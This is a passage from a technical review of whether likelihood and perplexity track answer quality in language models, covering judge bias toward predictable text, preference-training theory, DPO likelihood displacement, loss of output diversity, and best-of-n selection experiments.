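Here p is the probability that the judge chooses a particular story. A negative b means the judge prefers predictable stories after allowing for length. If training creates this preference, b should become more negative at each stage.

| Stage | OLMo-2 | Zephyr |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | −0.057 | +0.024 |
| After imitating example answers | −0.048 | +0.023 |
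| After preference training | −0.064 | +0.076 |
| After training on checkable tasks | −0.069 | No such stage |

Training barely strengthened OLMo-2's preference for the more predictable story, and it weakened Zephyr's. In an average pair of stories, one had about 50% higher perplexity than the other, and the OLMo-2 base judge favored the more predictable one by only about 2.3 percentage points. The researchers estimated that training could have strengthened a judge's preference by at most about 5 points, even in pairs with unusually large differences in perplexity.

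These results don't contradict the evidence of likelihood bias. That evidence compares judges with people, while Nik Khah and Bahreini compare each judge with earlier versions of itself. A judge could overrate predictable text by the same amount before and after training. The stories in each pair also came from different stages of training, and later stages wrote more predictable stories, so the experiment can't fully separate a preference for predictability from a preference for the work of better-trained models. It also used only ten story prompts and two families of small models, so it can't settle the question for current large judges.

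The wording of the question mattered more than predictability. As a check on basic competence, the judges compared stories with copies whose words were in random order. Every judge passed when asked which story was better, but when asked which was more creative, both base models passed and every trained model failed. One version of Zephyr chose the scrambled text 87% of the time, perhaps because it took "creative" to mean "unusual".

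### Separating fluency from helpfulness

These preferences can make a test of perplexity circular. Suppose a developer draws ten answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the lowest perplexity, and asks a judge to compare it with a random one. If the judge favors predictable text, the selected answers will win more than half the time even if they are no more useful. The developer will conclude that low perplexity tracks helpfulness, although the experiment has partly measured the judge's bias toward it.

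The problem is most serious when the same model computes the perplexity and judges the answers. A judge from another model family helps only partly. Nik Khah and Bahreini measured how much more predictable each story was to a trained model than to its base model. The results from the two families largely matched, with correlations of 0.68 for OLMo-2's stories and 0.80 for Zephyr's. Wataoka and colleagues suggest combining several judges and giving each one less weight on texts that are very predictable to it.

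Fluency is part of what makes an answer helpful, so it would be a mistake to remove all of its effect from the ratings. Clear instructions take less time to read and are easier to follow. A rater who prefers a well-written answer to an equally correct but confusing one is usually right, and some of the typicality effect in HelpSteer may reflect this.

An experiment could test whether fluent answers deserve their higher ratings, mislead raters, or both, by measuring how well people use the answers as well as how they rate them. Researchers would write each answer in four versions, fluent or awkward and correct or wrong, keeping the claims the same in the fluent and awkward versions. One group would rate the answers, and another would use them for a task with a checkable result, such as setting up a device or choosing the right dose in an exercise. If people did better with the fluent version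 of a correct answer, its higher rating would be at least partly deserved. If the fluent version of a wrong answer got a higher rating than the awkward one and led to at least as many mistakes, fluency would be misleading the raters.

It is hard to change a text's predictability without changing its quality. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of getting less predictable stories from Zephyr, and paired each story with a more ordinary one of similar length. For two of the methods, they scored four pairs for coherence without knowing which story was which.

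| Method | Average change in perplexity | Coherence scores out of 5 | Scores of the paired stories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking for an improbable story | −3% | Not scored | Not scored |
| Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 | +116% | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Choosing the less predictable of two ordinary stories | +19% | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking had almost no effect, and each of the other methods produced at least one broken story. In one, a map shows a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. The researchers judged the more predictable story better in six of the eight pairs, so a model judge that did the same might just prefer stories that make sense. The sample was very small, and four pairs were deliberately extreme, but the results show why a study must check quality separately before it treats a preference for predictable text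 as a bias.

Nik Khah and Bahreini recommend using a stronger writer, or stories that people wrote and have already rated for quality. Factual answers may be easier to work with than stories, because an editor can reword an answer and then check it claim by claim against the original.

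## What training on human preferences changes

After a developer trains a base model on human preferences, an answer's perplexity can be measured with either the base model or the resulting aligned model. The two models can rank the same answers in opposite orders by perplexity.

The usual goal of preference training is to earn high scores from a reward model without moving far from the base model. In symbols, training maximizes the average reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the base model, where a larger β makes moving away more costly. This problem has a known exact solution:

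q(y) = p(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here p(y) is the probability of answer y under the base model, q(y) its probability under the aligned model, and r(y) its reward. Z is a constant for each prompt that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives:

log q(y) = log p(y) + r(y)/β − log Z

An answer can therefore be probable under the aligned model because it was already probable or because it earns a high reward. Here are two invented 50-token answers to one prompt, with Z set to 1 so that log Z is zero:

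| | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base log-probability | −60 | −70 |
| Scaled reward, r/β | 5 | 20 |
| Aligned log-probability | −55 | −50 |
| Base perplexity | 3.3 | 4.1 |
| Aligned perplexity | 3.0 | 2.7 |

Selecting by likelihood would return A if the base model scored the candidates and B if the aligned model did. Preference training often starts from a model already trained to imitate example answers. The formula still holds, with that model in place of the base model.

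Training can make a model's output more or less probable under the base model. The formula implies that a little training makes the output more probable if high-reward answers were already the more probable ones, and less probable if they weren't. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports the first pattern in models rewarded for correct answers instead of human approval, whose responses had lower and lower perplexity under the base model as training went on. *SAGE* (2026) describes a training method that encourages unusual solutions. Models trained this way produced more responses with high base perplexity than models trained the standard way, but the comparison covers only two geometry problems, with 64 responses per model.

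### The trade-off across large samples

Tan, Valvoda and colleagues (2024), in *A Probability-Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models*, use the formula to show that base probability and reward must trade off across large samples. The argument has three steps:

1. Rearrange the formula. An answer's base log-probability plus its scaled reward equals its aligned log-probability plus log Z.
2. Draw N answers at random from the aligned model. Their average aligned log-probability will be close to −H, where H is the aligned model's entropy, for the same reason that a long run of coin flips has close to the expected share of heads. The chance of missing by ε or more is at most V/(Nε²), where V is the variance of a single answer's log-probability. If V is 400, for example, 40,000 answers will come within 1 of the target at least 99% of the time.
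3. Put the two together. The sum in step 1 must also be nearly constant on average:

average log p + average r/β ≈ log Z − H

Suppose again that Z is 1 and the average log-probability under the aligned model is −50. The average scaled reward must then be 10 if the average log-probability under the base model is −60, and 20 if that average is −70.

The proof needs only a finite entropy and a finite variance, and Tan and colleagues show that Transformers have both. It also covers models trained without a reward model, because one can define a reward from any pair of models as β times the difference between their log-probabilities, plus a constant. A reward defined this way measures only how much more or less probable training made a text.

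The result is also limited to a fixed sampling method. In a large random sample, the average base log-probability and the average reward each settle near a fixed value, so repeated samples all land close to one point on the trade-off line. Moving along the line requires a different way of sampling, such as a higher temperature. The proof doesn't guarantee that the sum stays constant when the sampling changes, so this has to be tested experimentally.

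Tan and colleagues first tried a toy version with 1,000 items in place of texts. They built 1,000 collections of 100,000 draws each to span a wide range of average base log-probabilities. Among the collections typical of the toy aligned model, the correlation between average base log-probability and average reward was −0.92.

They then tested a version of Llama 2 7B trained to be helpful, along with the reward model used in its training and the model that training started from. The aligned model wrote two answers to each of 1,000 prompts for each of 25 combinations of sampling method and temperature. They randomly resampled these answers to make 2,000 large collections per combination. Across all 50,000 collections, the correlation between probability under the starting model and reward was −0.93. Higher temperatures gave answers that were less probable under the starting model and had higher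 rewards.

That correlation is weaker evidence than the number of collections suggests. All 2,000 collections for a combination come from the same 2,000 answers, so there are effectively only about 25 data points. The correlation also uses total log-probability, so the same pattern would appear if higher temperatures led to longer answers and the reward model scored longer answers higher. It might be weaker for perplexity.

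In a further test on a model based on Mistral 7B, the correlation was −0.97. This is weaker evidence because the researchers computed the reward from the probabilities of the two models, so a text with a low base probability tends to get a high reward by construction.

### Why single answers show the opposite pattern

When Tan and colleagues compared single answers instead of averages, the more probable ones tended to have higher rewards. The rank correlation was 0.43 for the toy items and 0.38 for the Llama answers. A pattern that reverses when one moves from individuals to groups is known as Simpson's paradox. This invented example shows how it can happen, with Z equal to 1 throughout:

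| | Base log-probability | Scaled reward | Aligned log-probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low temperature, text 1 | −20 | 18 | −2 |
| Low temperature, text 2 | −60 | 10 | −50 |
| Low temperature, text 3 | −100 | 2 | −98 |
| **Low temperature, average** | −60 | 10 | −50 |
| High temperature, text 1 | −30 | 28 | −2 |
| High temperature, text 2 | −70 | 20 | −50 |
| High temperature, text 3 | −110 | 12 | −98 |
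| **High temperature, average** | −70 | 20 | −50 |

Within each group, the more probable texts have higher rewards, and this is generally true across all six texts. But the group with the lower average probability has the higher average reward.

Neither correlation shows whether selecting by likelihood works, because selection compares answers to the same prompt. The correlation of −0.93 is across whole collections, and the correlation of 0.38 is across answers to 1,000 different prompts, some of them probably easier than others.

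"Quality" in these results also means a reward model's score, which reflects the raters' mistakes. If raters liked confident answers regardless of accuracy, a collection could move up the trade-off line by becoming more confident without becoming more accurate.

### How typicality bias fits in

The trade-off seems to contradict typicality bias. If raters prefer text that is probable under a base model, less probable collections should have lower rewards. To work out what the bias does to the aligned model, Zhang and colleagues put their formula for ratings, true usefulness plus α times the base log-probability, into the formula for q:

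q(y) ∝ p(y)^γ × exp(r_true(y)/β), where γ = 1 + α/β

For equally useful answers, only the first factor matters. If γ is 2 and one answer is twice as probable as another under the base model, it becomes four times as probable under the aligned model. For instance, a model that Zhang and colleagues tested gave California about 95% of the time when asked to name a US state. Any state is a correct answer, so even a small bias towards familiar states can determine which one the model gives.

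The trade-off still holds with a biased reward. Suppose α equals β, so that the bias adds exactly log p to the scaled reward, and the average aligned log-probability is again −50:

| Average base log-probability | Scaled reward needed | Part from the bias | Part from usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −60 | 10 | −60 | 70 |
| −70 | 20 | −70 | 90 |

The less predictable collection must be more useful by 20 instead of 10, because it must also offset the raters' bias against it. The two findings are compatible because typicality bias concerns answers that are equally useful, while the trade-off concerns collections with the same average probability under the aligned model.

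### Raising the probability of preferred answers

Many developers skip the reward model and train directly on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The best-known method is direct preference optimization, or DPO. For each pair, it minimizes:

loss = −log σ( β × [change in log-probability of the preferred answer − change for the rejected answer] )

The function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and the changes are measured relative to the starting model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes. If the log-probability of the preferred answer falls by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 18, then with β at 0.1 the loss drops from 0.69 to 0.24, even though the preferred answer becomes about 150 times less probable.

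Training on preference pairs often lowers the probability of the preferred answer as well as the rejected one, which researchers call likelihood displacement. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, attribute it partly to pairs whose two answers are nearly the same. In one pair from a popular dataset, both answers say that Dan got a coke out of the cooler, and the preferred one adds that Dan is the protagonist. Making the rejected answer less likely then makes the preferred one less likely too.

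Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace the problem to the DPO loss. They prove that this loss also fits a flawed version of the training problem, which penalizes moving away from the starting model only on the answers in the dataset. If some answer outside the dataset has at least as high a reward as those in it, every solution to the flawed version cuts the probability of the dataset's answers to at most 1/e (about 37%) of its starting value.

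The probability that some responses lose in training goes to others. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) reports a worrying case in which training a model to refuse unsafe requests moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied.

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether developers should keep preferred answers as probable as possible. They trained two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters, using DPO and two related methods at six settings per method. During training, they tracked the log-probability of preferred answers in a held-out set and used a reward model to compare the trained model's answers to 433 prompts with those of GPT-3.5-Turbo and other systems.

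Making the preferred answers more probable did not reliably improve the results. A curve fitted the relationship better than a straight line, with about a quarter less error, and the best models often gave the preferred answers a mid-range probability. Widening the gap in probability between preferred and rejected answers did not reliably help either, and very wide gaps sometimes coincided with worse results. Length doesn't seem to explain this, since the average length of the models' answers had no significant correlation with the probability of the preferred ones.

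The best probability for a model to give preferred answers depends on the task. Models that gave them a higher probability did better on two sets of trivia questions, while models that gave them a somewhat lower one wrote more varied text. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several earlier studies that found DPO tends to harm performance in mathematics and reasoning. It adds that displacement can do more damage there because few responses to such problems are correct.

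Shi and colleagues also found that the entropy of the ten most probable next tokens can warn that the probability of preferred answers has fallen too far. Entropy rises at first, as other tokens catch up with those in the preferred answers. If it then starts to fall, the other tokens have overtaken them and the model is concentrating on those instead. With DPO, entropy often began to fall at about the time the model started to do worse in the reward model's comparisons, so a developer could use the fall to decide when to stop training.

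Newer methods that limit displacement have had modest success. Yang and colleagues multiply the rejected answer's term in the loss by a number below 1. This makes preferred answers more probable, but the model then ranks fewer pairs correctly, so they recommend a number close to 1. With such a number, their models could beat DPO in conversation tests. Pipano and colleagues changed the penalty and got less displacement, but they describe the results as competitive with DPO, which suggests that displacement was not reducing performance much on those tests.

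All these studies compare models with one another, so they don't test whether the most probable of one model's samples is its best.

### When training narrows or widens the output

Aligned models usually give less varied answers than their base models. *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (2025) found that aligned models also do worse at tasks that require unpredictability, such as games in which a player should randomize moves.

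Preference training isn't always the main cause of lost variety. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested 13 versions of the open model Olmo 3 7B, saved after different stages of training. Each version generated 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, and the researchers measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

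| Version | Imitating examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | −7 | 93% |

The Think version lost most of its variety while imitating about 2.3 million worked solutions from just two other models. The Instruct version started from this model, and training on examples from a wider range of sources restored some of the variety. DPO then removed much of it. But DPO slightly increased variety on three mathematics and programming tasks for Think and on one for Instruct, so the same method can have opposite effects depending on earlier training.

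Some of the lost variety consisted of errors. When only correct answers were counted, less than 10% of the narrowing remained on one coding test, compared with 57% to 64% on mathematics and 83% on a test of following instructions. RL-Zero kept its variety but solved only 50% to 61% of a set of school mathematics problems, while Think solved 93%.

Varied wording can hide a loss of variety in content. On creative writing, a score for variety of vocabulary rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for Think, while a score for variety of meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A judge model still preferred Think's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. Judging stories one at a time can't show how similar a model's stories are to each other.

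*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured variety by wording. It drew ten answers to each of 200 TruthfulQA questions and grouped those that shared many word pairs. Qwen3-14B's base version averaged 9.26 groups per question, and its aligned version averaged 3.58. For 28.5% of the questions, all ten aligned answers fell into one group, compared with 1% for the base version. The base version's figure probably overstates how much its answers varied in content, because two wordings of the same claim can land in different groups.

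Further training need not narrow a model's output. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared models with the people they were supposed to imitate. They divided the chance that two of a model's answers match by the chance that two people's answers match. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers are less varied than people's, and a ratio below 1 means they are more varied. For example, if people split evenly between two options, their answers match 50% of the time. If a model picks one of those options 90% of the time, its answers match 82% of the time, and the ratio is 1.64.

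On three large opinion surveys, three of the four instruction-trained models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After training on more than about 3,000 real responses, all four had medians within 10% of 1 on every survey. Training on small datasets could make the ratios worse. The model that started closest to human variety reached 2.22 on one survey before its ratio fell back towards 1. On programming problems, two models started out more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and training on human solutions moved all four towards the human level.

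This remedy works because the models were learning to reproduce the full range of human answers. More data would not have the same effect in preference training, because even a perfectly trained model ends up with the reweighted distribution q. That distribution can be much narrower than the range of answers people would give.

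## Experiments that pick the most probable of n samples

The most direct way to test likelihood selection is to check how often the answers it picks are right. If a score is unrelated to correctness, its picks will be right about as often as a random sample, so beating a random sample shows that the score contains some information about correctness. But greedy decoding or a low temperature also gives a fairly good answer with one sample instead of n, so selection is only worth using if it beats those too.

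In 2021, OpenAI researchers tested Codex, a model that writes programs, on the HumanEval programming problems. A version trained further on correct functions solved 37.7% of the problems with one sample per problem. It solved 44.5% when the researchers drew 100 programs per problem and kept the one with the highest average log-probability per token. At least one of the 100 programs was correct for 77.5% of the problems. Picking the program with the highest total log-probability could do slightly worse than picking one at random.

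The 2022 paper that introduced majority voting as "self-consistency" compared it with likelihood selection, which it called sample-and-rank. Extra samples improved likelihood selection a little, but improved voting far more. *LLMs Can Generate a Better Answer by Aggregating Their Own Responses* (2025) cites earlier evidence that likelihood selection does substantially worse than voting.

### Up to 50 samples at temperature 1

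A model can easily compute the probability of a finished answer, but finding its most probable answer can take too much computation to be practical. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggested that models may therefore have good answers that ordinary decoding fails to find. They used the term "sharpening" for any method that shifts a model towards the answers it scores highest, and used best-of-n selection as a simple way to do it.

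The researchers tested seven models: four from Microsoft's Phi-3 family, Llama 3.2 3B, Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct. The six tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH), true-or-false logic puzzles, and multiple-choice questions in college biology, physics and chemistry. Each model wrote 50 responses per question, for up to 256 questions per task, at temperature 1 and with a limit of 512 tokens per response. The researchers ranked the responses by total log-probability and simulated smaller values of n by drawing subsets of the 50.

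Selection beat a single sample at temperature 1 for every combination of model and task. It beat greedy decoding for at least one model on every task, and on at least one task for every model, but greedy decoding may still have done better in many combinations.

Accuracy usually levelled off at about 10 or 20 samples, and in some cases it fell as n grew. Huang and colleagues give two reasons for the declines. First, log-probability is a poor guide when the model is bad at the task, as with Llama 3.2 3B. Second, total log-probability favours short responses, which leave out the written steps that help a model reach the right answer, as happened with GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct on GSM8K. Drawing more samples worsens this second problem by raising the chance that at least one response omits these steps. If 3% of responses omit them, that chance is 26% with 10 samples and 78% with 50.

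Average log-probability and majority voting generally gave larger improvements than total log-probability. Much larger gains were possible, since almost every question had at least one correct response among the 50. This means little for the multiple-choice tasks, though, because 50 random guesses among four options would almost certainly include the right one.

Huang and colleagues also found that correct responses tended to have higher log-probabilities than wrong ones. This comparison is weaker evidence for selection than the accuracy results because it pools responses to easy and hard questions.

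Finally, they tried to get the benefit of selection without drawing 50 samples every time. They trained some of the models on their own most probable responses, then drew single responses at temperature 1. Compared with greedy decoding from the original model, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy was 19% higher on MATH, 12% higher on the logic puzzles and 2% higher on GSM8K. Mistral's was 9% higher on MATH. These figures somewhat overstate the gains because they come from the best point during each training run. On MATH, the trained Phi model was still slightly less accurate than selection from 50 samples.

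### From 4 to 64 samples at temperature 0.6

Kang and colleagues tested perplexity on LiveBench-Math, a set of mathematics problems released after their test model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the model was less likely to have seen the answers in training. They repeated the experiment five times. Their baseline, the first response from which a program could extract an answer, was right 17.7% of the time.

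Selecting by perplexity gave better responses when n was small, but accuracy levelled off or declined after 16 samples. With self-certainty, the score the paper proposes, accuracy kept improving up to 64 samples.

Responses with no answer can't explain why perplexity stopped helping on LiveBench-Math, because Kang and colleagues removed every response without an extractable answer before comparing the scores. Perplexity did favour such responses in their separate analysis of MATH problems. They say that these responses often come from repetition, stopping too early, or long reasoning that never follows the instructions.

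Removing those responses probably made perplexity look better than it would in ordinary use. A developer can apply the same filter to mathematics problems, where a program can look for a final answer in a fixed format, but no equally simple filter exists for essays or advice.

### Opposite effects of length

Length is a more likely cause of the plateau. Kang and colleagues plotted perplexity against response length for the LiveBench-Math samples and found that longer responses tended to have better perplexity scores. Huang and colleagues selected by total log-probability instead and got responses that were too short.

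Here are three invented responses to one mathematics question:

| Response | Tokens | Average log-probability | Total log-probability | Perplexity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A wrong answer with no working | 10 | −0.50 | −5 | 1.65 |
| A correct solution with working | 200 | −0.15 | −30 | 1.16 |
| A wrong solution that keeps restating itself | 500 | −0.08 | −40 | 1.08 |

Total log-probability selects the bare answer, and perplexity selects the repetitive one. Neither selects the correct solution.

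Total log-probability favours short responses by construction, but the formula for perplexity does not inherently favour long ones. Perplexity favours long responses when their later parts are easier to predict than their earlier parts. This is common in mathematics, because by the end of a solution the model is mostly reusing numbers and expressions it has already written. The sampling settings may also contribute. Kang and colleagues excluded the least likely tokens at each step, and cite earlier work in which perplexity fell as text grew longer when such a cut-off was strict.

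The layout of a response can also affect its score. *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) found that methods that use log-probability to choose worked solutions as training data are biased toward solutions with longer steps. One plausible reason is that the first few words of a step are hard to predict, and these words make up a smaller share of a solution with longer steps.

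Length affects both the average and the total log-probability, but the average has usually done at least as well as the total, including for Codex and in the experiments by Huang and colleagues. The choice should matter less when the candidates are about the same length.

### How much of the gain comes from temperature

In both papers, accuracy improved at first and usually stopped improving somewhere between 10 and 20 samples. The papers seem to disagree partly because their comparisons differ. Huang and colleagues present likelihood selection as a success compared with single answers, while Kang and colleagues, who were mainly interested in whether another score could do better, present perplexity as inferior.

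The temperature matters too. In *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026) drew candidates at a temperature of 0.25 and reported the accuracy of single samples at that temperature. They used MATH500 (500 competition problems) and GPQA Diamond (difficult multiple-choice science questions). The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Baseline" is the paper's term for decoding without sharpening.

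| Test and model | Baseline | One sample at 0.25 | Highest total | Highest average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B base | 39.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 | 67.2 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 75.4 | 75.9 | 77.0 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 38.9 | 41.7 | 43.8 | 43.8 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B base | 28.6 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 32.2 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 35.9 | 35.1 | 36.5 | 36.5 |
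| GPQA, Phi-3.5-mini | 29.1 | 29.4 | 28.6 | 28.7 |

For the Qwen base model on MATH500, selection by average log-probability scored 28 percentage points higher than the baseline, but 24 of those points came from lowering the temperature and only 4 from selection. Selection by total log-probability did slightly worse than a single sample at the low temperature. On GPQA, selection and a single low-temperature sample differed by less than 1.5 points in every comparison, or about three questions, which is too few to show an effect.

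Lowering the temperature removes many of the errors that selecting by likelihood would avoid. Suppose that 30% of a model's responses at temperature 1 contain an odd token that ruins them, and that 70% of the rest are correct. A random sample is right 49% of the time. If the ruined responses are always less probable than the others, selecting the most probable of ten samples will almost always avoid them, and accuracy will rise to about 70%. If a lower temperature cuts the share of ruined responses to 2%, a random sample is right about 69% of the time. Selection can then add little more than a percentage point, even though likelihood still distinguishes ruined responses from the others just as well.

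This could explain why Huang and colleagues found that selection always beat random sampling but did not always beat greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also avoids most odd tokens. To beat it consistently, a score has to distinguish fluent right answers from fluent wrong ones.

### Searching harder for probable answers

Talwar and colleagues also tried selecting more strongly for probable text. They started 16 answers to each question, and after every 64 tokens they kept the four most probable partial answers and copied them to get back to 16. On the mathematics problems in MATH500, this beat a single low-temperature sample for all three models, with scores of 70.0%, 76.9% and 45.6%. On the science questions in GPQA, it did worse than the single sample for all three, with 29.7%, 32.6% and 26.5%.

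They then trained models to prefer probable answers directly. The training target was the power distribution, which raises the probability of each complete answer to a power and rescales the results to add up to 1. They used a power of 4, so an answer that was twice as probable as another before training should be 16 times as probable afterwards.

The Qwen base model collapsed into very short responses. Talwar and colleagues argue that best-of-n selection avoids this collapse because it doesn't get close enough to the target. If they are right, likelihood selection works with this model partly because it is a weak search. The collapse is also consistent with the exact searches described earlier, in which a base model's most probable output was often empty.

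Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did not collapse after the same training, probably because training on conversations had already taught it how long an answer should be. Its single responses were correct 78.4% of the time on MATH500 and 41.0% on GPQA, better than any form of selection in the comparison. The trained Phi-3.5-mini scored 43.6% on MATH500, no better than ordinary likelihood selection. A stronger preference for probable answers can therefore help an aligned model a lot, but it doesn't always.

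*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), which proposed sampling from the power distribution, reports that responses with higher probability under the base model tend to show better reasoning, but that maximizing probability is not necessarily best.

### The same question or different questions

Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, test most directly whether total log-probability can be used to choose among answers to the same question. They used base and aligned models with up to 8 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. They tested the models on MATH500, GPQA, programming, medicine, general knowledge and IFEval, which checks whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a required format.

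The first comparison was between answers to different questions. More probable answers were usually correct more often, and this relationship was strongest on MATH500. The main exception was base models on IFEval, whose more probable answers were correct less often.

They then took 32 answers to the same question, drawn at a temperature of 0.25, and computed the rank correlation between log-probability and correctness. Across all the questions, the correlations for the Qwen3 models were spread evenly around zero, so for a typical question the more probable answers were no more likely to be right. The average correlation was positive only on MATH500. Log-probability was therefore more useful for detecting errors than for selecting answers.

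Zenn and Geiping tested picking the most probable of 8, 16 or 32 samples, along with several other methods that favour probable text. Changing a method's settings almost always produced more probable answers, but accuracy fell about as often as it rose. No method reliably beat a single sample at a temperature of 0.25 across the tests, even with the setting that had turned out best.

These findings don't contradict the consistent gains over random sampling at temperature 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.25 removes most of the ruined responses. A token with a 5% chance at temperature 1, against a single alternative with 95%, has about a 1 in 130,000 chance at 0.25. Nearly all the remaining candidates are fluent, and their small differences in probability may depend more on wording and length than on correctness.

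The task and the model also matter. Likelihood selection has done best on mathematics, perhaps because correct solutions to a problem resemble each other more than the many possible mistakes do. Zenn and Geiping also found that the correlation tended to be more positive for questions the model answered correctly more often, although the results varied widely. This supports Huang and colleagues' suggestion that log-probability is a poor guide when a model is bad at the task. It also limits the method's value, because selection is less necessary when a model usually gets the question right.

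### Fluent steps and sound reasoning

A solution can be wrong even if every sentence in it is predictable. Kang and colleagues give an example in which a model factors a quadratic equation incorrectly and then does the remaining calculations without a mistake. Those later steps have about the same perplexity as the later steps of a correct solution.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Reasoning or Fluency?*, tested this more systematically. They drew ten solutions per question at a temperature of 0.8 and selected one using average log-probability or one of two related scores. They then selected again from the same solutions after changing the scoring to disrupt the links between steps. In one version, the model scored each step without seeing the earlier steps. In another, it scored the solution with its steps in random order. In a third, a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, did the scoring.

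The table shows the percentage of selected solutions that were correct:

| Test and model | Normal scoring | Steps scored separately | Steps shuffled | Small scoring model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH500, Qwen3-8B | 95.6 | 95.4 | 95.6 | 95.0 |
| MATH500, Llama-3.1-8B | 46.2 | 39.4 | 41.4 | 36.8 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 49.6 | 46.2 | 48.8 | 44.0 |
| GPQA, Qwen3-8B | 52.0 | 45.5 | 44.4 | 32.8 |
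| GPQA, Llama-3.1-8B | 29.3 | 26.8 | 24.2 | 24.2 |
| GPQA, Phi-3.5-mini | 21.7 | 24.2 | 27.8 | 22.7 |

Kim and Kim conclude that these scores mainly measure local fluency, because accuracy hardly changes when the links between steps are removed. They report an average drop in accuracy of less than 1% in the text, but their table shows several much larger drops, including 19 points for Qwen on GPQA with the small scoring model and 7 points for Llama on MATH500 when it scored the steps separately.

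The cases with little change are also hard to interpret. Qwen solved over 95% of the MATH500 problems, so most of its ten solutions to a typical problem were probably correct, and almost any selection method would do well. On GPQA, Phi scored below the 25% expected from guessing, so selection had no benefit to lose. The experiment shows that a score can often pick a correct solution without using the order of its steps, but not that the scores ignore reasoning altogether.

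### Reasoning models and open-ended tasks

Tests of plain likelihood selection on the newest models are hard to find. The experiments above published in 2026 used models from 2024 and 2025 with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Zenn and Geiping's main experiments also limited answers to 3,072 tokens and turned off the Qwen3 models' reasoning mode, in which a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers.

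Work on reasoning models tends to use other scores. *Compare to Correct* (2026) ran best-of-n selection on three Qwen3 models in reasoning mode, using self-certainty and another measure of confidence. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) studied several such measures on models including Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B. In most of its tests, the measures separated right answers from wrong ones better across questions than among answers to the same question, much as Zenn and Geiping found for log-probability.

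Long reasoning should make the effects of length worse. Suppose two responses both have a perplexity of 1.3, but one has 5,000 tokens and the other 8,000. Their total log-probabilities differ by almost 790, so selection by total log-probability would effectively choose the shorter response. Perplexity avoids that problem, although a single decisive mistake can have little effect on it.

There is some related evidence from difficult mathematics. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) tested a base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Instead of best-of-n selection, it used a method that repeatedly rewrites parts of a response and tends to keep the more probable version. The table compares this method with ordinary sampling at a temperature of 0.6:

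| | Ordinary sampling | Search for probable responses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct on 30 problems from 2025 | 9.6% | 13.8% |
| Correct on 90 problems from 2022–2024 | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| Responses without a final answer | 12.2% | 22.4% |
| Responses ending in repetition | 6.7% | 13.1% |

The search improved accuracy on the smaller set of problems, but only to the level of greedy decoding, and it did not improve accuracy on the larger set. It also roughly doubled the share of responses that had no answer or ended in repetition. Kang and colleagues had to remove these kinds of response before they compared perplexity with other scores.

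There is even less evidence for open-ended tasks such as advice and essays. The ModeX paper includes news summaries, but most of the experiments use questions with a checkable answer. Tests without an answer key also have the circularity described earlier, because people and model judges both tend to favour predictable text.

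## Why accuracy rises, levels off or falls as n grows

In the experiments above, likelihood selection usually stopped improving between 10 and 20 samples, and sometimes it then got worse. This happens because the selected answer comes from higher in the score range as n grows. On average, the best of 4 samples scores higher than about 80% of a model's answers, and the best of 64 scores higher than about 98%. With a large n, accuracy depends almost entirely on whether the highest-scoring answers are correct.

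*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves that, for independent answers to one question, the accuracy of picking the top-scoring sample approaches the share of correct answers in the highest-scoring group as n grows. This holds whatever the average correlation between score and correctness. The paper is about imperfect verifiers, such as reward models and model judges, but the proof applies to any score, including log-probability.

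### The top-score limit

Sort a model's possible answers into groups by score, from lowest to highest. Let R_b be the probability that a single sample falls in group b or a lower one, and c_b the share of answers in group b that are correct. Then:

accuracy(n) = sum over all groups of (R_bⁿ − R_b₋₁ⁿ) × c_b

The part in brackets is the probability that b is the highest group among the n samples, which means that all n fall in group b or lower and at least one falls in b. As n grows, Rⁿ shrinks to zero for every group except the top one, where R is 1, so accuracy approaches the top group's share of correct answers.

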